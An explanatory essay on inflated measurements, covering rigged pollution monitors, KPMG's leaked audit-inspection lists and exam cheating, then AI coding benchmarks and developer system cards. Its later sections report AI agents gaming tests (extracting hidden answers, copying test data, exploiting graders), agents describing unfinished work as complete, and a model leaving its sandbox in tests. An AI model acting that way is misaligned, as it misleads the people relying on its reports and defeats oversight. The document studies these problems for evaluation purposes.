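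Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, and too large to attribute to chance in 33 of them, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread. A tendency of new instruments to read higher than old ones seems a less likely explanation, because it would tend to raise the figures everywhere, and in more than a quarter of cities they did not rise.

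The old figures had misled residents as well as the central government. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents had been taking fewer precautions than they would have if they had known the true levels.

Local officials could still lower an automated station's reading by spraying water near the sensor. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to outside firms that it selected and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then gave more of their other contracts to these firms. After firms received such contracts, their stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements showed no change.

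## Audit firms that learned in advance which audits would be inspected

Gujarat's auditors could not tell which readings an engineering college would check, so inventing any of them was risky. The American audit firm KPMG avoided that kind of risk in 2015, 2016 and 2017 by obtaining confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect.

KPMG checks the accounts of public companies, which pay it to do so. Investors cannot see how carefully it works, so in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect a sample of each firm's audits. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors question the auditors and read their *workpapers*, the files in which they record what they checked. The PCAOB then publishes a report on the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates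 American financial markets, oversees the PCAOB and can punish audit firms itself.

### What a deficiency rate measures

Readers of these reports mostly look at the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency. A deficiency is serious if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts are right. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. The centre is an industry body, but restatements are public and easy to count.

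Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the "Big Four", audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in the 2020 inspections to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The 2024 rate for all inspected firms combined was 39 per cent. The latest reports, from August 2026, put the Big Four's 2025 rate at 8 per cent. Deloitte and EY each had 5 per cent, PwC 9 and KPMG 13, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

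The PCAOB picks many audits for inspection because they look risky, so none of these figures estimates the share of all audits that are deficient. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 100 of them risky, and that 40 per cent of the risky audits and 5 per cent of the others are deficient. The true deficiency rate is 8.5 per cent. If inspectors choose 40 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, they should find a rate of about 33 per cent. If they choose 20 risky and 30 ordinary ones the next year, the rate should fall to 19 per cent, although the firm's work is no better. A change in the published rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the firm's work has changed.

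### How the lists reached KPMG

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46 per cent), up from 34 per cent the year before. The SEC's accountants were highly critical. KPMG responded partly by hiring Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what followed, and KPMG admitted the facts in that order.

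Before Sweet left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied its list of the KPMG audits it would inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. On Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality nationally, asked him over lunch whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet testified that the next day Middendorf told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

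The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked nearly all the files, but it helped partners prepare for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also shared the selection criteria with a consultant KPMG had hired to predict which audits would be inspected the following year.

On 28 March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader angry about a missed promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a friend who had left the PCAOB for KPMG. He read her the names of 13 companies whose audits would be inspected, so KPMG did not have to rely on predictions. Holder told Sweet, who immediately told Middendorf and two other partners, Thomas Whittle and David Britt.

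### What KPMG did with the files

KPMG had already signed its opinions on these companies, but it could still edit the files because auditing standards gave firms 45 days after signing to put their papers in order. The standards also required auditors to finish their checks before signing, so the 45 days were meant for filing, not for more auditing.

Seven of the listed banks belonged to a programme in which KPMG's national office monitored audits of loan-loss allowances, the money a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work in this area. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the seven files and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make. Britt hid the purpose of the review by telling the partners on all 35 bank audits in the programme that the office was gathering information to conclude the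 programme.

The inspectors then made no comments on how KPMG had audited general loan-loss allowances, unlike in earlier years. They thought two of the reviewed audits were so good that they wanted to find out why. The size of the improvement worried Whittle, because if KPMG could not get the list again, the deficiencies might return the next year and be hard to explain.

After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements, and six of those audits had deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances. KPMG had not prepared for these inspections, and the results contrasted sharply with those of the original ones. The PCAOB had presumably put the banks that worried it most on its first list, so the replacements should, if anything, have done better. But the sample was small, and inspectors who had just been deceived may have looked harder. The SEC also did not say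 how many deficiencies the revisions had removed, so the contrast doesn't measure their effect exactly.

It is easy to see why the inspected audits no longer represented the rest. If 60 per cent of a firm's bank audits are deficient and inspectors pick seven at random, the chance that all seven are clean is

0.4<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.0016

or about 1 in 600. Seven clean files would normally be strong evidence that the firm's true rate is well below 60 per cent. But a firm that knows which seven the inspectors will read can make those seven look clean, whatever the state of the other 28, and the result then says nothing about them. Test questions that leak to an AI developer cause the same problem.

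KPMG could use a list to create either an inflation gap or a coverage gap. In 2016 the audits were over, so revising the papers could create an inflation gap by making the work look better without improving the opinions KPMG had signed. In early 2017 Wada supplied a preliminary list and then a final one of 47 audits, many weeks before KPMG would finish its files. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use", and he and Whittle assigned extra staff to two audits on the preliminary list. Extra staff may really improve an audit, but results from audits that received special attention would still have overstated the quality of the others. Inspectors could not have found this coverage gap by reading the selected files more carefully.

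The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG itself. Sweet warned some partners that their audits were on the 2017 list, and one of them suspected where he had got his information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the leak before anyone had changed the relevant files. Half of the audits reviewed in the 2017 inspection were deficient, according to *KPMG 2018 PCAOB Inspection Report*, an article on the trade news site Going Concern.

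### The penalties and the vacated convictions

KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams. It had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls and the investigation of the cheating. It now locks electronic files within two business days of issuing an audit report, which leaves much less time to revise them.

Prosecutors charged six people. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty, while Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted the two men of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

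The convictions then failed on a point of law. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in December 2022 an appeals court held, in a case about leaked plans for health-care regulations, that a regulator's confidential plans were not property. In a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the Second Circuit in July 2023, prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning applied to the inspection lists, which had only regulatory value. In December 2023, the court granted their request to send the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

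The trial judge also threw out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that Holder's included a conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, which the ruling on property had not affected. These rulings do not cast doubt on whether the leak happened. KPMG's admissions stand, and Compliance Week reports that in 2021 the SEC indefinitely barred Britt and Whittle from practising before it as accountants.

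### Cheating on training and ethics exams

Auditors also have to pass exams, some to get or keep their licences and others because their firms require them. The exams are meant to show that an auditor understands accounting rules and professional ethics. Since 2019, regulators have found cheating on these exams at all of the Big Four.

| Firm | Regulator and year | People involved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
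| KPMG (US) | SEC, 2019 | Staff at every level, no total published | $50 million, including the inspection leak |
| EY (US) | SEC, 2022 | 49 on licensing ethics exams, hundreds on other courses | $100 million |
| KPMG Netherlands | PCAOB, 2024 | More than 500 | $25 million |
| Deloitte Netherlands | PCAOB, 2025 | Hundreds | $3 million |
| PwC Netherlands | PCAOB, 2025 | Hundreds | $3 million |
| EY Netherlands | PCAOB, 2025 | Hundreds | $2.5 million |

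The count for KPMG Netherlands comes from Ho (2024), *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*, and the split of the 2025 fines comes from GRC Report's *Audit Giants in the Netherlands Fined $8.5 Million*. Between 2021 and April 2024, the PCAOB sanctioned nine firms over shared answers (PCAOB, 2024), so the three Dutch orders of 2025 bring the total to at least 12.

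Most of the cheating was colleagues emailing each other the answers, which produces an inflation gap. Some auditors at KPMG in the United States also found that the web link to an exam contained the pass mark, and they lowered it before they started. A few passed with less than 25 per cent of their answers right. The exam had measured their knowledge correctly, but KPMG's records showed their failing scores as passes, which is a reporting gap.

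Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 EY auditors used a software flaw to pass exams with as few as one correct answer. The firm punished them and repeatedly told staff not to cheat, but added no new controls to detect cheating. On 19 June 2019, two days after the KPMG order, EY's American chair warned all staff again. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answers after that message.

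On the day of the chair's warning, the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating, and an EY employee reported that a colleague had emailed them the answers to an ethics exam. EY replied to the SEC on 20 June, citing five earlier matters and giving the impression that it had no current problem. Senior lawyers at the firm knew about the employee's report by 21 June, but EY never corrected its reply. By autumn, its own investigation had confirmed cheating in several offices. The SEC learned of this only in March 2020, from the PCAOB, which EY had chosen to tell first.

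Some of the people responsible for KPMG Netherlands' answers to the regulator had themselves cheated on tests. Marc Hogeboom, the firm's head of assurance, had subordinates sit with him while he took online tests, according to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024). In March and June 2022, the firm told the PCAOB that it had seen no indications of answer sharing. Hogeboom sat on the management board that reviewed those statements. The chairman of the supervisory board had also received help with tests.

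After a whistleblower came forward that July, KPMG Netherlands said three more times that it had not known of anything earlier. In December Hogeboom gave the chief executive a partly false account of one incident, and she told nobody for about six months. The truth came out in June 2023, when a second whistleblower named him. The PCAOB fined him $150,000 and barred him from working for the firms it regulates. He and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, unlike KPMG and EY in the United States, which had admitted the facts.

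### Were the audits wrong?

The orders establish that hundreds of auditors held false evidence of their competence, but not that they audited badly. An auditor who copied the answers may still have known the material, and many at EY said they had cheated because they were busy. Others there said they could not pass after several attempts, which is more worrying because they had apparently not learned what the exam covered.

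A retest could have separated the two groups. KPMG made staff retake the training exams that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit, but the SEC reported no scores from the retest. Many of the firms fined for cheating had perfect PCAOB inspections at the time, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Made a Triple Sweep of Big 4 Cheaters*, which is openly scornful of the fines. This may mean that the exams test little that an audit requires, but an inspection covers only a few audits, so a clean result is weak evidence about the abilities of hundreds of staff.

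The same caution applies to the inspection leak. Six deficient bank audits do not mean that six banks had published wrong accounts.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB must still by law inspect firms and publish the results. It is reconsidering parts of a new standard for firms' quality controls, which the SEC approved in September 2024, because the standard may impose unnecessary costs (PCAOB, 2026).

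The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8 per cent during this upheaval. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, doubts that better auditing explains all of the fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a single year, and he puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

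Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, which the law allows firms to request before a report is published. The board dated its KPMG and Deloitte reports 21 May 2026 and its EY report 22 July. A dispute over the findings about EY could explain the delay. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process, and there is no public evidence that EY asked for any change.

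His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a change in which audits the PCAOB chose. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* reports that BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, still had rates in the 30s, which is some evidence against general leniency. Inspectors were evidently still finding deficiencies, so either the Big Four's inspected audits really were better or somebody treated those four firms more gently.

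A separate deficiency rate for randomly chosen audits would avoid the problem of a changing sample, but it would be imprecise. If inspectors found two deficient audits in a random sample of 15, the firm's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. For now, Kramer suggests that a client company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor, ask the firm for the draft inspection findings and what changed before publication. The firm is free to share this information with the committee, but the public cannot see it.

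## Coding benchmarks for AI and the judgement of people who would use the code

In the best-known tests of AI coding, a program checks whether the work is good enough, which makes the tests easy to repeat for every new model. When human developers reviewed the same kind of work, they accepted much less of it than the program did.

### How hidden tests score a code change

Open-source software projects publish their code, and anyone can report a fault or propose a change. Each project's *maintainers*, the developers responsible for it, decide whether to merge a change into the shared code. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses already resolved reports from 12 such projects. It tests AI *agents*, which are models with software that lets them read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agent gets the original report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own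 change.

Hidden tests determine whether the change passes. Each is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the fault. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

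In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how often it could use the agent's work. Benchmark tests only check what the code does when it runs. A change can pass them all and still be hard to read, lack documentation or ignore the project's conventions. It may also come without new tests, which maintainers need when they next edit that code.

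### What reviewers thought of the changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small attempt to measure that gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read its attempts at 15 of the tasks and judged that every attempt needed more work before the projects could merge it.

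Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time a whole task had taken.

Fifteen attempts by one model are too few to establish how often its changes are good enough to merge. Even if 18 per cent were, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in 20. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

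METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March, in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know which changes came from a model, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written ones. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34 per cent, for example, would become 50 per cent.

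On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the models' changes passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but some broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

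The size of the adjusted gap depends on the 68 per cent figure, which is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some changes that their project had already merged. If so, the 68 per cent figure is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

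METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model compared was from 2025, and later ones may do better. The finding is about how to read a score. A company that took 58 per cent as the share of changes it could merge would have greatly overestimated that share.

### Tests that reject correct changes

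The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although the report never mentioned that name. An agent that fixed the fault but gave its function another name would fail. In another problem, the tests checked three faults because the original developer had fixed them together, but the agent received a description of only one.

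OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9 per cent, so better models had little room left to score higher.

METR found much less of this kind of error. Maintainers reviewing for METR looked at failed changes for 27 problems and would have accepted only one. But METR did not choose these changes at random, and a maintainer can reject working code because it is badly written. OpenAI asked a different question, whether the tests could fail a correct change, so both findings may be right.

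A score can also be too low because of how the testers run the model. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models it tests and raised the limit on how much text they could process. It reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that performance improved significantly. The models had not changed, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

### Answers the models had already seen

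The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. Researchers call this *contamination*. To look for it, OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini produced the fix for one problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

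GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the option and roughly which later version of the software introduced it.

Contamination has an effect similar to that of KPMG's leaked inspection lists, except that an AI developer can train on the answers by accident. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds. Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

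The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for abandoning the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better. That is a fair reason for caution, but OpenAI also found contamination in its own model and published examples that other people can check.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark made by Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation.

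OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of them, while human engineers found faults in 249. Many of the faults were tests that were too strict or instructions that left out something the tests required. But the engineers also judged that 9.4 per cent of all the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

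A pass rate of 80.3 per cent means that a model passed 587 tasks. If 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Broken tasks can evidently raise a score as well as lower it. OpenAI doesn't explain how models pass them, but lax tests, lucky guesses about missing requirements and contamination could all contribute.

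### Shortcuts to a high score

An agent with a web browser and a command line can sometimes find an answer instead of working it out. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score is evidence of an ability only if an agent needs that ability to earn it. They examined the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a run as misleading only if they had evidence that the benchmark had left a shortcut open, that the shortcut had raised the score and that the grader had given credit for the result. A run could count as misleading because of a faulty grader, even if the agent had done nothing clever.

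The share of successful runs that were misleading varied widely between benchmarks. On Frontier Science, which is meant to test independent scientific reasoning, 331 of 494 successful runs were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper containing the solution and copied from it. Five other sets of runs had no misleading cases. The rates for SWE-bench Verified (23 of 106) and SWE-bench Pro (14 of 130) don't represent those benchmarks as a whole, because the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious.

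An AI model made these judgements, and the researchers checked some of them by hand. On Frontier Science, the model identified 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 runs with no copying. Errors of that size would not change the overall findings.

To measure the effect on a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without the shortcut from the score with it:

G = S<sub>exploit</sub> − S<sub>intended</sub>

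The inflation gap from a shortcut could be estimated in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest value came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. On Frontier Science, answers that closely matched the source paper scored 0.85 on average, while the others averaged 0.40. The five cases include only shortcuts that someone had found and could measure, so they show that inflation can be large but not how large it usually is.

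Some shortcuts look like good programming. One benchmark timed an agent's code but let it process the same inputs beforehand as a warm-up. The agent's program stored the answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Programmers often store results this way, so a reviewer who saw only the code might have admired it. Searching for a published solution is also useful in ordinary work, but it does not show that an agent could solve a problem nobody has solved.

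### Why GPT-5.6 Sol had three time horizons

METR often summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial work designed to expose the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

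| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

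log-odds of success = a − b × log<sub>2</sub>(task length in hours)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal zero when success and failure are equally likely. The time horizon is therefore 2<sup>a/b</sup> hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 3.5 and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 97 per cent of one-hour tasks and 62 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and its horizon is 2<sup>3.5</sup>, or 11.3 hours. If more lenient grading of the long tasks reduces b to 0.5, success at eight-hour tasks rises to 88 per cent, but the horizon rises to 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 hours. No task in the set is nearly that long, so the figure depends on extending the curve far beyond the data.

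None of the three ways of scoring cheating is neutral. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. For someone who would use the code, the usual method of counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible, since a program that only exploits a fault in a test is useless outside that test.

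METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its evaluation was not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

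### When the agent reports on its own work

Developers can create a reporting gap by choosing which scores to publish. An agent can create one too, because the person who assigned the work often reads its summary instead of the code. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that exaggerated their achievements, played down problems and declared unfinished work complete. His examples come mostly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

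He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different concurrency model. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the agent presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice for backward compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

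In Greenblatt's work, the agents usually admitted a problem if he asked about it, but did not volunteer it. Asking directly is therefore an easy check, at least for now. Having another AI review the work also helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the first agent's write-up, even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A run with cheating could look better than one without, even if it accomplished less.

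His account is one person's experience and gives no counts to compare across models. He says his tasks are unusually hard, difficult to check and run with little supervision, and that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see much less of this. Some colleagues told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He is often unsure whether an agent is misleading him or failing to understand the task.

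Many people at AI companies disagree with Greenblatt and think current models do try to do what people ask. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure it had. Greenblatt doubted that the improvement was large for work like his, though he had not used the model for it. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

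A developer who had seen the same behaviour ran a small pilot with four models, 20 runs each. The developer asked each model to improve a spam filter by adding new examples to its instructions, and showed the model the messages that would later be used to test the filter. Copying those messages would raise the score without making the filter better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. The models disclosed the copying in only two of those 26 runs. After a complaint, they copied test messages again in five of the 26.

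The pilot used one simple task and a few older models, so it can't show how common this is. Its more useful contribution is the idea of scoring the same work twice, once with a measure the model can game and once with one it can't. The pilot did not test the filters on new messages, so nobody knows how much the copying inflated their scores.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Research is much harder to check with tests than a software fix is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the model could not have seen the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and powerful computers to produce its own paper. One author from each original paper then graded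 the result.

Both reviewers rejected the agent's paper, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agent's opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own, and the agents did all the necessary engineering. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. One agent's early attempts at a method did not work, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Both agents spent less than half of their money. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses.

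The agents also had AI review their drafts. The review they ran themselves never recommended acceptance and found many of the same faults as the human experts, but it usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts were much harsher. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

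Unlike Greenblatt, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the evidence didn't support them. In five instances a helper agent misstated or invented results, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught every one. The difference may be due to the newer model, those instructions or the small number of runs.

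There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without people. The study has no equivalent of METR's set of human-written changes, so it can't show how these graders would have judged competent human work. Still, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

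### What defenders of benchmarks can answer

A defender of coding benchmarks can point out that human review is slow, expensive and, as the 68 per cent shows, inconsistent, while an automated test can compare dozens of models on hundreds of problems under the same conditions. Better instructions or a round of comments might also fix many of the faults maintainers complained about, and plenty of software does not need the documentation that a large open-source project requires. METR says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, and objects only to treating the score as a direct measure of usefulness.

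METR's data provides a partial check on whether test scores rank models well. METR calculated time horizons for all five models, first from the tests and then from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
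| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, so choosing the model with the best test score would have worked well. But GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last because maintainers rated its code quality much lower. The estimates are rough, and a difference of a minute or two between models may mean nothing. They suggest that the test ranking is least reliable for comparing models from different companies, whose code may differ in ways the tests ignore. Contamination could distort the ranking further if one company's model was trained on more of the answers than another's.

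Test scores also appear to rise faster than maintainers' approval rates, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about the size of the gap at a given time. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference in yearly growth shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error several times as large.

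## AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities

AI developers want high coding scores because they attract customers. On tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a low score is more convenient, because a high one can commit the developer to costly safeguards. An overseer's main worry is therefore that a model can do more than its developer reports.

Developers publish most of this evidence in a *system card*, a report on how they tested a new model and what they concluded. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean.

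### From a threshold to a published conclusion

A developer first sets *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, and commits to certain steps once a model has one. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Another threshold, for research, is whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's own development.

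Developers can't test for dangerous capabilities by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins such as written questions, harmless planning exercises and simulated break-ins. A model that refuses dangerous requests would score low on these tests even if it could do the tasks. Testers can get round this by using a "helpful-only" version that has had less safety training, as Anthropic did when it measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign.

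Finally, the developer compares the results with those of earlier models, considers any tests by outsiders, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer has no formula for making this decision from the scores. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had disqualified an earlier model.

### The evidence in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2

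Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The table lists the system card's main safety conclusions. The last row's figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

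| Anthropic's conclusion | Some of the evidence | What remained a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below CB-2 | In expert exercises, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | What score would have been too high |
| It cannot carry out novel cyberattacks entirely on its own | It solved 341 of 869 problems in one hacking test, but nearly all of another | Whether such problems resemble a whole attack |
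| It has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's models are improving 1.88 times as fast as before | How much of the increase is due to AI |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | It went outside its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios | Whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |

In the biology evaluation, participants worked on one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the graders doubted that the plans would work, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

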